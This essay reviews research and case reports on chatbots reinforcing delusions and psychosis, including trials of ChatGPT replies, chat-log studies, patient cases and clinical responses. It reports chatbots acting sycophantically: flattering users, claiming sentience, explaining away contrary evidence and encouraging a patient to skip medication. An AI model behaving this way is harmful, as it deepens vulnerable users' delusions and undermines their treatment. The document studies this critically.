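Elaine Shen, Amandeep Jutla and colleagues tested whether chatbots agree with users' delusions. Their paper, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, appeared in JAMA Psychiatry in March 2026. The researchers wrote 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send, based on an interview that clinicians use to identify people at high risk of psychosis. They paired each one with an ordinary message of similar length and wording.

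On 28 and 29 August 2025, the researchers sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT, which produced 474 replies. The versions were GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users; GPT-4o, the previous paid default; and the free version that anyone could use without an account. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, working blind to limit the effect of their expectations.

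All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. The table gives the odds ratio for each, which is the odds of a worse rating for a psychotic message divided by the odds for an ordinary one. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if clinicians had found fault with a hypothetical 5% of the replies to ordinary messages.

| Version | Odds ratio | 95% range | Faulty replies to psychotic messages, if 5% for ordinary ones |
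|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto | 9.1 | 4.2 to 21.0 | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 14.2 | 6.1 to 37.2 | 43% |
| Free version | 43.4 | 18.4 to 112.8 | 70% |

Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reported that GPT-5 Auto gave less appropriate replies to psychotic messages nine times as often as to ordinary ones. This mistakes a ratio of odds for a ratio of rates. In the made-up example, the odds are nine times as high but the rate is only about six times as high, and for the free version the odds are 43 times as high but the rate is 14 times as high.

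The ranges for all three versions overlap. GPT-5 Auto and GPT-4o overlap so much that the difference between them could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that GPT-5 was safer than the model it replaced. The ranges for GPT-5 Auto and the free version barely overlap, which can happen even when the difference is real. Shen and colleagues compared these two versions directly and found that psychotic content raised the odds of a bad reply about a third as much in GPT-5 Auto as in the free version (p = 0.005). People who paid therefore got better replies, but those replies were still far from reliable.

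Messages that expressed grandiosity or disorganised thinking were more likely to get inappropriate replies than messages that expressed delusions. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result is what one would expect from a flattering chatbot. It can praise a user who says he has a special gift, whereas a claim that his neighbours are poisoning him may trigger a safeguard.

The ratings are only indirect evidence that ChatGPT strengthens delusions. A good reply to a psychotic message should recognise the symptom, avoid reinforcing it, treat it as urgent and point to help. A reply that gently questioned a belief but never mentioned a doctor could get a worse rating without making the belief any stronger. Shen and colleagues plan to rate these four elements separately in future studies.

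According to the article, OpenAI had released at least two newer versions of ChatGPT by the time of publication. The results describe the August 2025 version, which some of the Vanderbilt patients may have used.

### What was in the chat logs

Chat logs can show what happens when a real person keeps talking to a chatbot, which tests with invented messages can't. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others were referred by the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and a few by journalists. The team kept only logs with signs of delusions, so the study can describe such conversations but not estimate how common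 they are.

The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers read samples, drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, and had the language model Gemini 3 Flash apply the codes to every message. The codes cover, for example, whether a user expressed a delusion and whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After a chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, one user came to believe he or she had found a way to see into the future. When the user decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot responded with flattery.

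Another case resembles the proposed loss of contrary voices, although the user still had people who disagreed. While discussing AI sentience, the user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted its story. The chatbot explained them away and persuaded the user that he or she was in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. That fits the step in which the user spends more hours with the chatbot, but a user who is already absorbed may both talk longer and express romantic interest. Moore was careful about causes, telling Harrison Dupré (2026) for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that chatbots seem to encourage such spirals "or at least play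 a role in" them.

The percentages are less reliable than one would expect from the number of messages, because one participant's logs account for 31% of the messages and two participants' logs for almost half. The model that coded the messages also assigned too many codes. When people checked a sample, they agreed with only 183 of the 299 codes it had assigned, and thought it had missed only eight.

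It is also unclear how similar these 19 people are to the Vanderbilt patients. The study had no official diagnoses for them, and the four who gave their ages were between 30 and 55, older than most people in a first episode.

### Whether users or chatbots kept the delusions going

A chatbot that endorses delusions might only be echoing a user who would have believed them anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using the logs of 19 people from the same project. Their software labelled 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages as endorsing a delusion. Checked against human raters, it flagged some messages wrongly and missed others. If its error rates were the same throughout the logs, the true shares would be about 26% and 13%, so chatbot messages would still have endorsed delusions about twice as often as user messages. Chatbot messages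 are usually longer, though, so each has more room for an endorsement.

Mehta and colleagues then built a statistical model of how each delusional message changes the chance of another:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + influence of the user's past messages + influence of the chatbot's past messages

Log-odds express probability on a scale where adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each delusional message adds some influence, which fades by a fixed proportion with every turn. The influence accumulates if new delusional messages arrive before it has faded. The table shows the model's estimates.

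| Influence | Strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average over the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a very strong effect on the chatbot, but only about 5% of that effect remained after two turns. A chatbot's delusional message had a weaker effect on its own later messages, but more than half of that effect remained after two turns, so it could build up. If every chatbot message endorsed a delusion, the accumulated influence on the next message would be about four times that of a single message. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion again.

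*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* attributes the loop between user and chatbot to the context window, the text that a language model can take into account. The window holds the chatbot's own earlier replies as well as the user's messages, which could explain why those replies have a lasting influence. Once the chatbot has written that a user is a prophet, it generates its next reply partly from that sentence, even if the user has changed the subject.

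To test whether chatbots influenced users, Mehta and colleagues refitted their model without that influence. The fit became much worse (p < 0.001), which supports the view that chatbots and users influence each other, rather than chatbots simply echoing users. But with 390,447 messages, even a very weak influence would be statistically significant. The average influence of chatbots on users, 0.38, multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5, which is a moderate effect.

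The model shows that one side's delusional messages help to predict the other's, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. For example, someone who has been awake for two nights may write more and more delusional messages whatever the chatbot replies. The labelling could also have exaggerated the influence. The software was given the three previous messages when it labelled each new one, so a delusional message may have made it more likely to label the next one delusional.

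Mehta and colleagues didn't examine what happened when a chatbot refused or corrected a delusion. They point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so even a chatbot that always disagreed might not have changed these users' minds.

### Why a test of single replies can miss the danger

Shen and colleagues rated one reply to each message, so the chatbot's context window was almost empty each time it answered. In the chat logs, the context window was often filled with weeks of conversation about a mythology that the person and the chatbot shared.

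Even without any drift, a small failure rate adds up. Suppose that a chatbot handles 99% of delusional messages well, and that each reply is independent of the others. It would do very well in a test of single replies, but over 300 messages the chance of at least one bad reply would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Each reply in a conversation depends on the earlier ones. If a bad reply makes the next one more likely to be bad, it also matters whether the chatbot recovers, which a test of a single reply can't measure.

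*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge whole conversations. It cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which language models did worse over several turns than in a single one. The problem has been known since at least 2023, when Microsoft temporarily capped the length of its Bing chatbot's conversations after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

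Several teams have since built longer tests. In Yeung and colleagues' test, a chatbot talked with a simulated user for 12 turns, and its earlier replies stayed in the context. For each turn, another language model scored whether the chatbot had brought the user back to reality, perpetuated the delusion or amplified it. Another test, SIM-VAIL, runs for up to ten turns and simulates people with different vulnerabilities, such as someone with psychosis who wants the chatbot to confirm a belief.

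AI companies have gone further in testing conversations about suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from 40-turn conversations. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. This apparent improvement won't necessarily extend to conversations with deluded users.

These results are dated, and newer chatbots may do better or worse, but the Vanderbilt patients used chatbots from the same period or earlier.

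Even 40 turns is short compared with the harmful conversations that Morrin and colleagues describe, which often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They suggest checking short tests against real transcripts of that length. Even a full transcript doesn't reliably reveal a person's state of mind, so they also want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they are of the belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to carry on. They would then have researchers find out how those people slept that night.

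## Whether the chatbot caused the psychosis

A chatbot can encourage a delusion in someone who would have become just as ill without it. Whether it caused a patient's psychosis depends on what would have happened to that patient without the chatbot, which nobody observed. The patient might have stayed well, fallen ill a year later, or fallen ill at the same time but less severely. The chatbot made a difference in all three cases, but the patient would have avoided the illness without it only in the first.

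Karthik Sarma, who wrote up the 26-year-old woman's case with Pierre, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Some of his patients with psychosis use chatbots heavily, but he isn't sure how the two are connected.

### Competing explanations

If a student develops psychosis after talking to a chatbot every night for a month, the chatbot may have contributed. University of Michigan Health's *AI and psychosis* says that psychosis often starts when a trigger, such as a strong drug or a sudden loss, affects a person with an underlying vulnerability. A chatbot that reinforces negative thoughts could be a new trigger. The clinician interviewed there had heard of such cases but had not yet treated one.

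Sarma told UCSF Magazine that a chatbot was unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no vulnerability, although nobody knows for sure. His view is hard to test because clinicians look for vulnerabilities after a person falls ill and can usually find one. Hudon and Stip list genes, childhood trauma, drug use, disrupted sleep, isolation and a habit of jumping to conclusions among the established risk factors, and most people have at least one of these.

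It is also possible that the illness drove the chatbot use. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when a manic episode is starting. The showers are an early sign of mania and don't cause it. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* raises the same possibility for people with emerging psychosis, who may seek out a chatbot's company. If the student's illness took the usual course, its first mild symptoms appeared about a year before he came to hospital, long before his month of heavy chatbot use.

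A third factor, such as sleeplessness, may instead have led to both the chatbot use and the psychosis. Someone who can't sleep has more hours to fill, and a chatbot is available all night. A made-up example shows how heavy users could have a higher rate of psychosis even if chatbots caused none of it. Of 100,000 people, 10,000 sleep very badly, and half of those use a chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Bad sleepers have a 1% chance of becoming psychotic and the others a 0.1% chance, whether or not they use a chatbot.

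| Group | People | Number who become psychotic | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot users | 14,000 | 59 | 4.2 |
| Everyone else | 86,000 | 131 | 1.5 |

Heavy users fall ill almost three times as often, although chatbots in this example do no harm at all.

Researchers could correct for differences in sleep by comparing heavy and light users who sleep equally badly. But if chatbot use keeps people awake, that comparison would hide the harm it does through lost sleep. To choose the right comparison, researchers need to know whether the bad sleep or the heavy use came first.

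These explanations can all be partly true of one patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause.

### What a first episode leaves open

A patient who had never been psychotic before using a chatbot may still have become psychotic for other reasons. Psychotic illnesses usually begin in young adulthood, and in Buck and Maheux's survey of Americans aged 18 to 25, about nine in ten had used generative AI. Most young Americans who become psychotic for the first time will therefore have used a chatbot beforehand, even if chatbots have no effect on psychosis.

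The Vanderbilt raters did not treat a first episode as proof that the chatbot had caused the psychosis. They judged the chatbot a catalyst, meaning it had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person, in only three of the 28 patients with AI psychosis. Even if all three were in a first episode, there were 14 other first-episode patients, out of 17, for whom the raters did not consider the chatbot a catalyst.

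The three catalyst ratings are also uncertain. Even when the notes show that a patient seemed healthy, began using a chatbot and then developed symptoms, the illness may have begun unnoticed before the chatbot use, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

The notes also cannot establish that a chatbot made an existing illness worse. The abstract of the Vanderbilt team's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, concludes that AI most often "exacerbated an existing condition by reinforcing distorted ideas". But psychosis often gets worse in its early stages before treatment, so some of these patients would have deteriorated anyway. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that reports of psychotic symptoms beginning or worsening during chatbot use cannot show that the chatbots caused or exacerbated them.

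Detailed case reports contain more information about the order of events and other possible causes. Three such reports, all on first-episode patients, support quite different conclusions.

### A woman who had not slept

The 26-year-old woman whom Pierre and colleagues treated worked in medicine and had experience with language models, though not with chatbots. She had been diagnosed with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic before.

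She first used GPT-4o after going 36 hours without enough sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She asked the chatbot ordinary questions, but also whether he had made a digital copy of himself that she was "supposed to find". She spent another sleepless night pressing it for more and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, and believed she could communicate with her brother.

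In the logs, ChatGPT encouraged the delusion, but she seems to have supplied the central idea herself. The phrase "supposed to find" suggests she already saw a purpose in the search, and she was short of sleep before the first message. Her doctors thought she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fueled by lack of sleep and increased activity. Sleeplessness and a stimulant could cause either one without a chatbot.

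Her second episode, three months later, allows a rough comparison with the first. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, and she had again lost sleep because of air travel. She was still using ChatGPT a lot, but it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Her delusions about her brother returned, largely without encouragement from the chatbot, and she also came to believe that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal.

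It supports that view only up to a point. The relapse shows that she could become psychotic without much encouragement once she had had one episode and had a delusion to return to. It doesn't show that she would have first developed the delusion without much encouragement. She also used a chatbot heavily both times, so the comparison concerns what the chatbot wrote to her and can't rule out an effect of the long hours she spent with it.

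Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions before the first admission. That seems right about the content of the delusions, and probably about how firmly she believed them. It is much less clear whether she would have been in hospital that week without ChatGPT, because a stimulant and two nights without proper sleep might have been enough to put her there.

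### A student with no history of mental illness

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with fewer of these complications. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then for advice on self-development, and then for deeply personal matters.

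Over eight weeks of intense use he developed severe mania. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently strengthened these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, but staff gave him sedatives against his will. His symptoms faded after he went home, and seven months later he was well and working full-time.

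The doctors found no drug use or physical illness, which makes two of the usual alternative causes unlikely. The thesis also gave him an ordinary reason to start using the chatbot heavily, so an emerging illness is a less likely explanation for that use than if he had suddenly begun confiding in a chatbot at night. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to showing that a chatbot made a healthy person ill.

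However, mania makes people talkative, restless and full of plans, so it could easily have caused the later shift to long personal conversations, much as it causes Sarma's patient to take showers. Bipolar disorder often begins in the twenties, and nobody has a personal history of it before their first episode. His recovery doesn't settle the question, because people with bipolar disorder can be well for years between episodes. Writing a thesis can also mean stress and late nights, with or without a chatbot.

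*Chatbots and delusions* proposes that agreeing with false beliefs is probably not the main way chatbots might bring on mania. It suggests four others: boosting a person's elated mood or self-esteem, keeping pace with racing thoughts, encouraging hypersexuality, and keeping the person from sleeping. If this is right, ChatGPT's approval of the stock market theory may not be what made the student manic, even if it is the most striking part of his story, because a chatbot that never agreed with the theory could still have kept him up all night.

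Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It does, but we can't tell from one patient how much the chatbot raised the risk of mania. Some students become manic while writing a thesis without a chatbot, and case reports about ChatGPT don't include them.

### A patient who was already ill

Heavy chatbot use almost certainly did not start the psychosis of the 19-year-old in the report by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, although he was in his first episode. When he came to a first-episode programme, he was already avoiding water for fear of "dissolving the messages" that he saw online. His long evenings with a chatbot he called Noah began later.

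The chatbot, Noah, may have prolonged the psychosis. When the patient told it about his worries over his antipsychotic, it repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. Patients who miss doses are more likely to stay ill, so the chatbot could have harmed him in a more ordinary way than through the feedback loop between chatbots and users. Doctors can also check for missed doses more easily than for most other ways a chatbot might do harm, for instance by measuring the level of the drug in a patient's blood.

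But the belief about chemicals was his own, and many patients with psychosis stop taking their medicine without advice from a chatbot, often because they don't think they are ill. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that this lack of insight could have contributed to the treatment failure.

His recovery doesn't identify the cause either, because the team changed several things at once. They switched him to a long-acting injection, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a pill. They also taught him how chatbots work and helped him use the chatbot less and join a support group. His delusions weakened over about three months. His condition closely followed his acceptance of the injections, which suggests that the medicine caused much of the improvement. But if the chatbot was the main reason he had skipped his pills, it was still part of the cause of his long illness.

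A patient like this could be one of Vanderbilt's first-episode amplifier cases. The chatbot may have strongly affected how long he stayed ill but played no part in causing the illness.

### The release of GPT-4o

The timing of the cases is another argument for a causal role. According to Psychiatric News, 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers linked this to the model's documented sycophancy. If a more flattering chatbot does more harm, cases should have become more frequent after the release.

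They did. The period after the release makes up about 57% of the time that the search covered, so at a constant rate it would have contained about 16 cases:

28 × 0.57 ≈ 16

By chance alone, 24 or more of the 28 cases would fall after the release in only about one in 800 such studies. The rate was about 4.5 times as high after the release as before, but with so few cases the 95% range is wide, roughly 1.6 to 18.

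The number of people using chatbots also grew. ChatGPT had hardly any users when the Vanderbilt search began. It had 500 million by April 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, and more than 900 million a week by February 2026. For growth alone to explain the rise in cases, the average number of users after May 2024 would have to be about 4.5 times the average before, for example 500 million compared with 110 million.

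According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), people had also started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. OpenAI had released GPT-4o almost exactly a year before that post, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the change in how people used ChatGPT.

Clinicians became more aware of the problem too. The first big wave of press stories came in the spring and summer of 2025, and psychiatrists who had read them were more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer. Asking was still far from routine in April 2026, when *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported on a proposal that therapists ask about AI as regularly as they ask about sleep and drinking. If the number of vulnerable people using chatbots doubled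 and clinicians became twice as likely to record a case, the number of recorded cases would quadruple without any change in the chatbots, which would explain almost all of the rise at Vanderbilt.

The dates of GPT-4o fit the argument only loosely. The update that became notorious for flattery reached all users on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. It was fully in use for only a few days of the 23 months after GPT-4o's release, so it can't be responsible for most of the 24 cases. OpenAI said the version it restored was more balanced, but that version wasn't necessarily free of sycophancy. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year without a specific test for sycophancy, so nobody can say with much confidence how sycophantic the model was in any given month.

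GPT-4o was also no longer the main model for much of the later period. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 arrived, but brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In January, when only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire it from ChatGPT on 13 February. The Vanderbilt search continued for two more months. Cases after August 2025 count as "after GPT-4o", but many of those patients may have been using a different model.

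The keyword "ChatGPT" matched the notes of only 15 of the 28 patients, so some of the other 13 may have used only other chatbots. Of the 19 people whose chat logs Mehta and colleagues studied, ten mostly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for eight. GPT-4o may be common in this group only because so many people used it at the time. *DelusionEval* (2026) suggests that the problem is not limited to GPT-4o. It gave newer chatbots 677 conversation histories, rebuilt from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals.

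The Vanderbilt team could test the timing argument further with data it already has. If greater awareness and wider use explain the increase, notes about neutral chatbot use should have increased by a similar factor after May 2024. If sycophancy explains it, cases of AI psychosis should have increased much more than neutral use. The comparison would be rough, though, because there were only 17 neutral users.

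The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 is a better test than its release, because it changed the model most people used almost overnight, while the number of users and clinicians' awareness changed more gradually. If GPT-4o was especially harmful, new cases should have fallen soon afterwards, but Vanderbilt alone has too few cases to show this. At an unchanged rate of about one case a month, eight cases would be expected there between August 2025 and April 2026, and chance alone would produce four or fewer about one time in ten. Twenty similar hospitals together could easily detect a fall of that size.

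### Studies that could settle more

The surest test of whether chatbots cause psychosis would be to assign people at random to an agreeable chatbot or a more sceptical one and see who became deluded. Mehta and colleagues rule this out as unethical. They regard their own method, which tests whether delusional messages from one side of a conversation help to predict those from the other, as the next strongest evidence. But their labels are based only on what people wrote and don't measure how firmly they believed it or how ill they were.

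An experiment that reduced chatbot use would be easier to justify than one that increased it. Researchers could randomly choose half of a group of heavy users, offer them help cutting down, and track symptoms in both halves. If the half that got help used chatbots less and their symptoms improved more, that would be good evidence that heavy use makes psychosis worse. It would provide little evidence about whether chatbots start the illness.

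Chat logs are more useful when researchers can match them to medical records. Moore and colleagues had long logs but no official diagnoses. López González reports that UCSF and Stanford University planned Sarma's study of patients' logs together and intended to use treatment records as well as psychiatric history. Messages are timestamped, so researchers could see whether a patient wrote about secret signs before the chatbot endorsed any, and whether the patient began sending messages after midnight before or after the first symptoms in the medical record.

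The project also includes patients with depression and other illnesses, who could serve as a comparison. If patients with psychosis received no more flattery than the others but responded to it differently, their vulnerability would look more important than the chatbot's behaviour.

One of Sarma's main aims is to find markers in the logs that could predict a crisis. A marker can predict an illness well without causing it, as his patient's showers do, so finding one would help doctors and companies but wouldn't show whether the chatbot caused the psychosis. The logs also begin only when a person starts to use a chatbot. Because the study recruits people who are already patients, it can't show how many others had similar conversations and stayed well.

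To test whether chatbot use causes psychosis, researchers would have to enrol people before they became ill and record their chatbot use, sleep, drug use and symptoms every week or so. At 50 new cases per 100,000 people a year, there would be about 15 cases among 10,000 people from the general population in three years, too few to compare heavy and light users. About 25% of people at clinical high risk develop a psychotic disorder within three years, so a study of 1,000 of them would include around 250 cases. If a fifth of the participants used chatbots heavily, the study would have a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in risk between heavy users and the rest.

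Such a study should run for longer than three years if possible. If chatbots only make psychosis start earlier, heavy users would have more cases at first, but the other participants would later catch up. If chatbots make people ill who would otherwise have stayed well, the gap would remain. The results would apply only to people who already had warning signs. Studying people like the Danish student, who had none that anyone had noticed, would require a much larger group.

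## What clinicians and developers can do

Sheffield told Psychiatric News that psychiatrists should start assessing how and how much their patients use AI, and regularly check in about their relationship with it. She also suggested validating patients' experiences so that they begin to rely on clinicians and family, instead of AI, to make sense of what is happening to them.

Clinicians can validate a patient's experience without agreeing with a delusion. If a student thinks that car number plates are sending him messages, a clinician can tell him that it must be exhausting to feel singled out all day. Carlbring and Andersson describe psychological treatment as a balance of support and gentle confrontation, but a sycophantic chatbot provides only the support.

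### Why the question should be routine

Few patients will bring up their chatbot use themselves. In November 2025, researchers surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, up from 13.1% a year earlier in a survey with slightly different wording. Of those who had, 63.3% had told no one, 28.0% had told a friend, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician.

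Among young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, 27.7% had asked a chatbot for advice, and the survey found no sign that they were more likely than other users to tell anyone about it. Of 100 such patients, about 28 would have asked a chatbot, and if the 16.4% figure holds for them, only four or five of those 28 would have told any adult. The survey didn't ask about psychosis, and people with delusions may be either more or less open about their chatbot use.

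A routine question also sounds less like an accusation. *The Parallel Consultation* recommends that clinicians first mention how many people use tools like ChatGPT for support, then ask "Have you tried that?" They should ask what the patient found helpful before raising concerns, and return to the subject at later visits. They should find out what the patient typed as well as what the chatbot replied, because the patient's message may reveal the symptom.

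Some clinicians have already started. The psychiatrist Stephan Taylor told University of Michigan Health that he now asks his patients with psychosis about chatbots.

### An interview with a first-episode patient

*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) groups the questions under five headings: AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. The table applies them, with invented answers, to the student with the number plates, who is now in his first psychotic episode.

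| Heading | What the clinician asks | The student's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | Which tools, how often, and what personal information he shares | ChatGPT, six hours a night; he uploads photos of neighbours' cars | Use is heavy and involves other people's information |
| Why | What AI gives him that other people don't | It takes the number plates seriously, and his flatmates laughed | He wants an explanation and has nobody to discuss it with |
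| Attachment | How he would describe the relationship, and how he feels without it | It's a tool, and he can go without it | He shows little emotional dependence |
| Reality and risk | Whether AI has changed his beliefs or treatment decisions, and whether he has discussed suicide or self-harm with it | He is now certain that a group is testing him; ChatGPT said pills might dull his insight; he has not discussed suicide with it | He needs a full assessment of his delusions, his safety and his refusal of medicine |
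| Effect on functioning | What has happened to his sleep, studies and relationships | He goes to bed at four and has missed three weeks of lectures | Restoring his sleep is an early aim of treatment |

A clinician who asked the student only whether he was attached to the chatbot would have found nothing wrong. Hudon and colleagues kept attachment separate from reality and risk because either can matter without the other. They also warn that the safety questions can't replace a proper risk assessment. The student might be suicidal even though he has never mentioned it to ChatGPT.

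They point out that a note such as "uses ChatGPT" doesn't help the next clinician much. A better note on the student would record that he has used it for six hours a night for five weeks to decode number plates, that he thinks it confirmed a plot, and that he is refusing medicine partly on its advice. It should also record whether he noticed the number plates before he asked ChatGPT about them. The suggested AWARE questions don't cover this, but the Vanderbilt raters would have needed to know it to distinguish an amplifier from a catalyst.

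A clinician should also ask how the patient interprets the replies, because a chatbot can reinforce a delusion without agreeing with it. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a 33-year-old man with schizophrenia, stable on medication, who asked ChatGPT for ordinary home safety advice. He came to read its generic answers as warnings meant for him, stopped his antipsychotic and relapsed.

Nobody has validated AWARE. Hudon and colleagues developed it from the literature and their own clinical judgement, and they present it as a teaching aid, not a screening test. They don't expect clinicians to ask every patient every question. Someone who uses ChatGPT only to summarise lecture notes probably needs to be asked only one or two.

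### Restricting a patient's access

Asking may not be enough if the chatbot is still advising the patient against treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to a London emergency department with his partner and a friend. About a week earlier, he had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours in total over six nights, and he believed his brain had been perfected and was linked to AI.

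He was talking to GPT-4o throughout, and it gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But when he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was seeking care. It therefore treated his hospital visit as evidence that he was well. When doctors prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine, he refused it and cited the chatbot's advice. They detained him under the Mental Health Act.

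On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine. Staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into a care plan for his devices, and at first his family also restricted his laptop access. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. He then went home and agreed to continue the restriction.

The restriction may have helped, but so may the olanzapine, the sleeping pills and the time that had passed since he took the drugs. The restriction remained part of his care plan at home, but he was mildly manic when he later entered a private unit.

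Shah and Morrin suggest that, where there is a clinical need, clinicians discuss a digital safety plan with acutely psychotic patients. The plan would restrict chatbot access during the illness, and relapse-prevention planning would include advice on safe AI use. They accept that restricting the man's chatbot access limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They considered the restriction justified because he lacked the capacity to make decisions about his chatbot use, and it was temporary and kept under review.

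Palaniyappan and Krishnadas took a gentler approach with the 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah. A peer-support worker had won his trust and learned about the long private conversations. The team avoided arguing about whether Noah was right and focused on the harm of skipping medicine. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas then worked out a plan with him in which he would delete his chat history, turn off the memory feature and use the chatbot only for brief, supervised tasks.

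Deleting the chat history makes sense because a chatbot's earlier replies can influence its later ones. But it also destroys evidence of how the delusion developed, so clinicians should ask the patient for a copy first.

A complete ban would take a useful tool away from some patients. The Danish records included 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, and a clinician quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Chatbot Risks Take Center Stage* had a patient who used ChatGPT between sessions to get journaling prompts and organise her priorities. According to ReachMD's *GPT-4 in Psychosis Psychoeducation* (2026), raters at a first-episode programme generally gave GPT-4 high marks for its answers to common questions from patients and families. However, the reading level was rather advanced, and the questions were requests for information rather than messages from someone who was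 deluded.

In the American survey, 91.7% of respondents who had asked a chatbot for advice called it at least somewhat helpful. This is weaker evidence of benefit, because someone whose chatbot confirms a delusion would probably also call it helpful.

Briefly restricting chatbot use seems reasonable when a patient is acutely psychotic and the chatbot is advising against treatment. Most outpatients are likely to do better with limits they have agreed to, because a clinic can't supervise every phone and a patient who expects a ban has a reason to hide his chatbot use.

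### What developers have changed

Shah and Morrin's patient later gave the same prompt to a different language model and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor or another health professional. Developers have been trying to make such replies more common.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress more reliably and guide people towards real-world help. More than 170 mental health experts contributed, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimates that the update cut the share of replies falling short of its standards by 65% in difficult mental health conversations. The reduction is relative, so if 10% of those replies had fallen short before, 3.5% still would.

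The other results were also mixed. Experts found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, or about six for every ten from the older model. On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time and failed in about 80 or more conversations.

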